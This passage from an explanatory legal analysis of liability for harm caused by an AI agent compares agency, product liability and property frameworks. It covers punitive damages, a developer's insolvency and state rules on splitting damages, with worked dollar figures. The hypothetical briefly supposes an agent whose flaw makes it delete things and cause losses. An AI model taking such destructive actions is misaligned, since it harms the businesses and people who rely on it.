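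Hiding the flaw could also lead to punitive damages. According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), the judge in the Tesla case told jurors to consider the company's knowledge of the danger in setting the amount. They awarded punitive damages of nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation. The same ratio would add about $1.4 million to the developer's $300,000. However, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the Tesla award violates both Florida law and the Constitution.

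The flaw would not affect the supplier's claim. It would help the wholesaler only if it also made the model more likely to delete things.

### If the developer is insolvent

If the original 60–40 split applies but the developer has no money or insurance, the visitor's compensation depends on whether state law makes the distributor cover the developer's share. In this example, $250,000 of the loss is medical bills and lost earnings, and $150,000 is for pain and suffering.

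| State rule | Distributor pays | Visitor goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant owes the full amount, as in some states | $400,000 | $0 |
| Each owes only its own share, as in Florida | $240,000 | $160,000 |
| Each owes all of the economic loss but only its own share of the rest, as in California | $340,000 | $60,000 |

In California, for example, the distributor would owe the whole $250,000 and 60% of the $150,000, which is $90,000.

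The distributor, unlike the visitor, chose the developer and could have asked for proof of insurance. This supports the full-amount rule, even though the rule seems harsh on a distributor that was only partly to blame. The European Union directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable companies are insolvent, but does not require them to.

The developer's insolvency changes nothing for the supplier and probably nothing for the wholesaler, because neither had a strong claim against the developer.

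### What each framework does best

Agency law works best for promises. It protects a supplier that reasonably trusted the agent, and it releases the company when the supplier should have known not to. Product liability is the most useful for physical injuries because it extends liability to the developer, and in Europe the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The property framework identifies the company that had control well, but outside the warehouse it offers few rules that an American court would apply today.

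The property and agency frameworks would both hold the distributor liable for all three losses, though usually under a rule that no court has adopted. If the distributor had built and trained the agent itself, it would also be liable under product liability law in the European Union, at least for the injury. The choice of framework therefore matters most when the developer and the operator are different companies.

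The wholesaler and the visitor would both rely mainly on negligence. The UK taskforce expects contract and tort law, mainly negligence, to deal with most harm from AI, and a majority of IMDA's lawyers thought existing common law could handle many cases. They were less sure what should happen when every company has been careful. In the United States, the visitor might then get nothing without proof of a defect, and the wholesaler would almost certainly get nothing.

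Some of the lawyers favoured strict liability for such cases, while others feared that it would treat careful companies no better than careless ones and expose them to unlimited claims. A compromise would restrict strict liability to high-risk uses, cap the damages, or limit liability to victims within a set number of "hops" of the agent. With a limit of one hop, the wholesaler could recover its $90,000, but a shop that ran out of boxes because the wholesaler could not deliver would get nothing.
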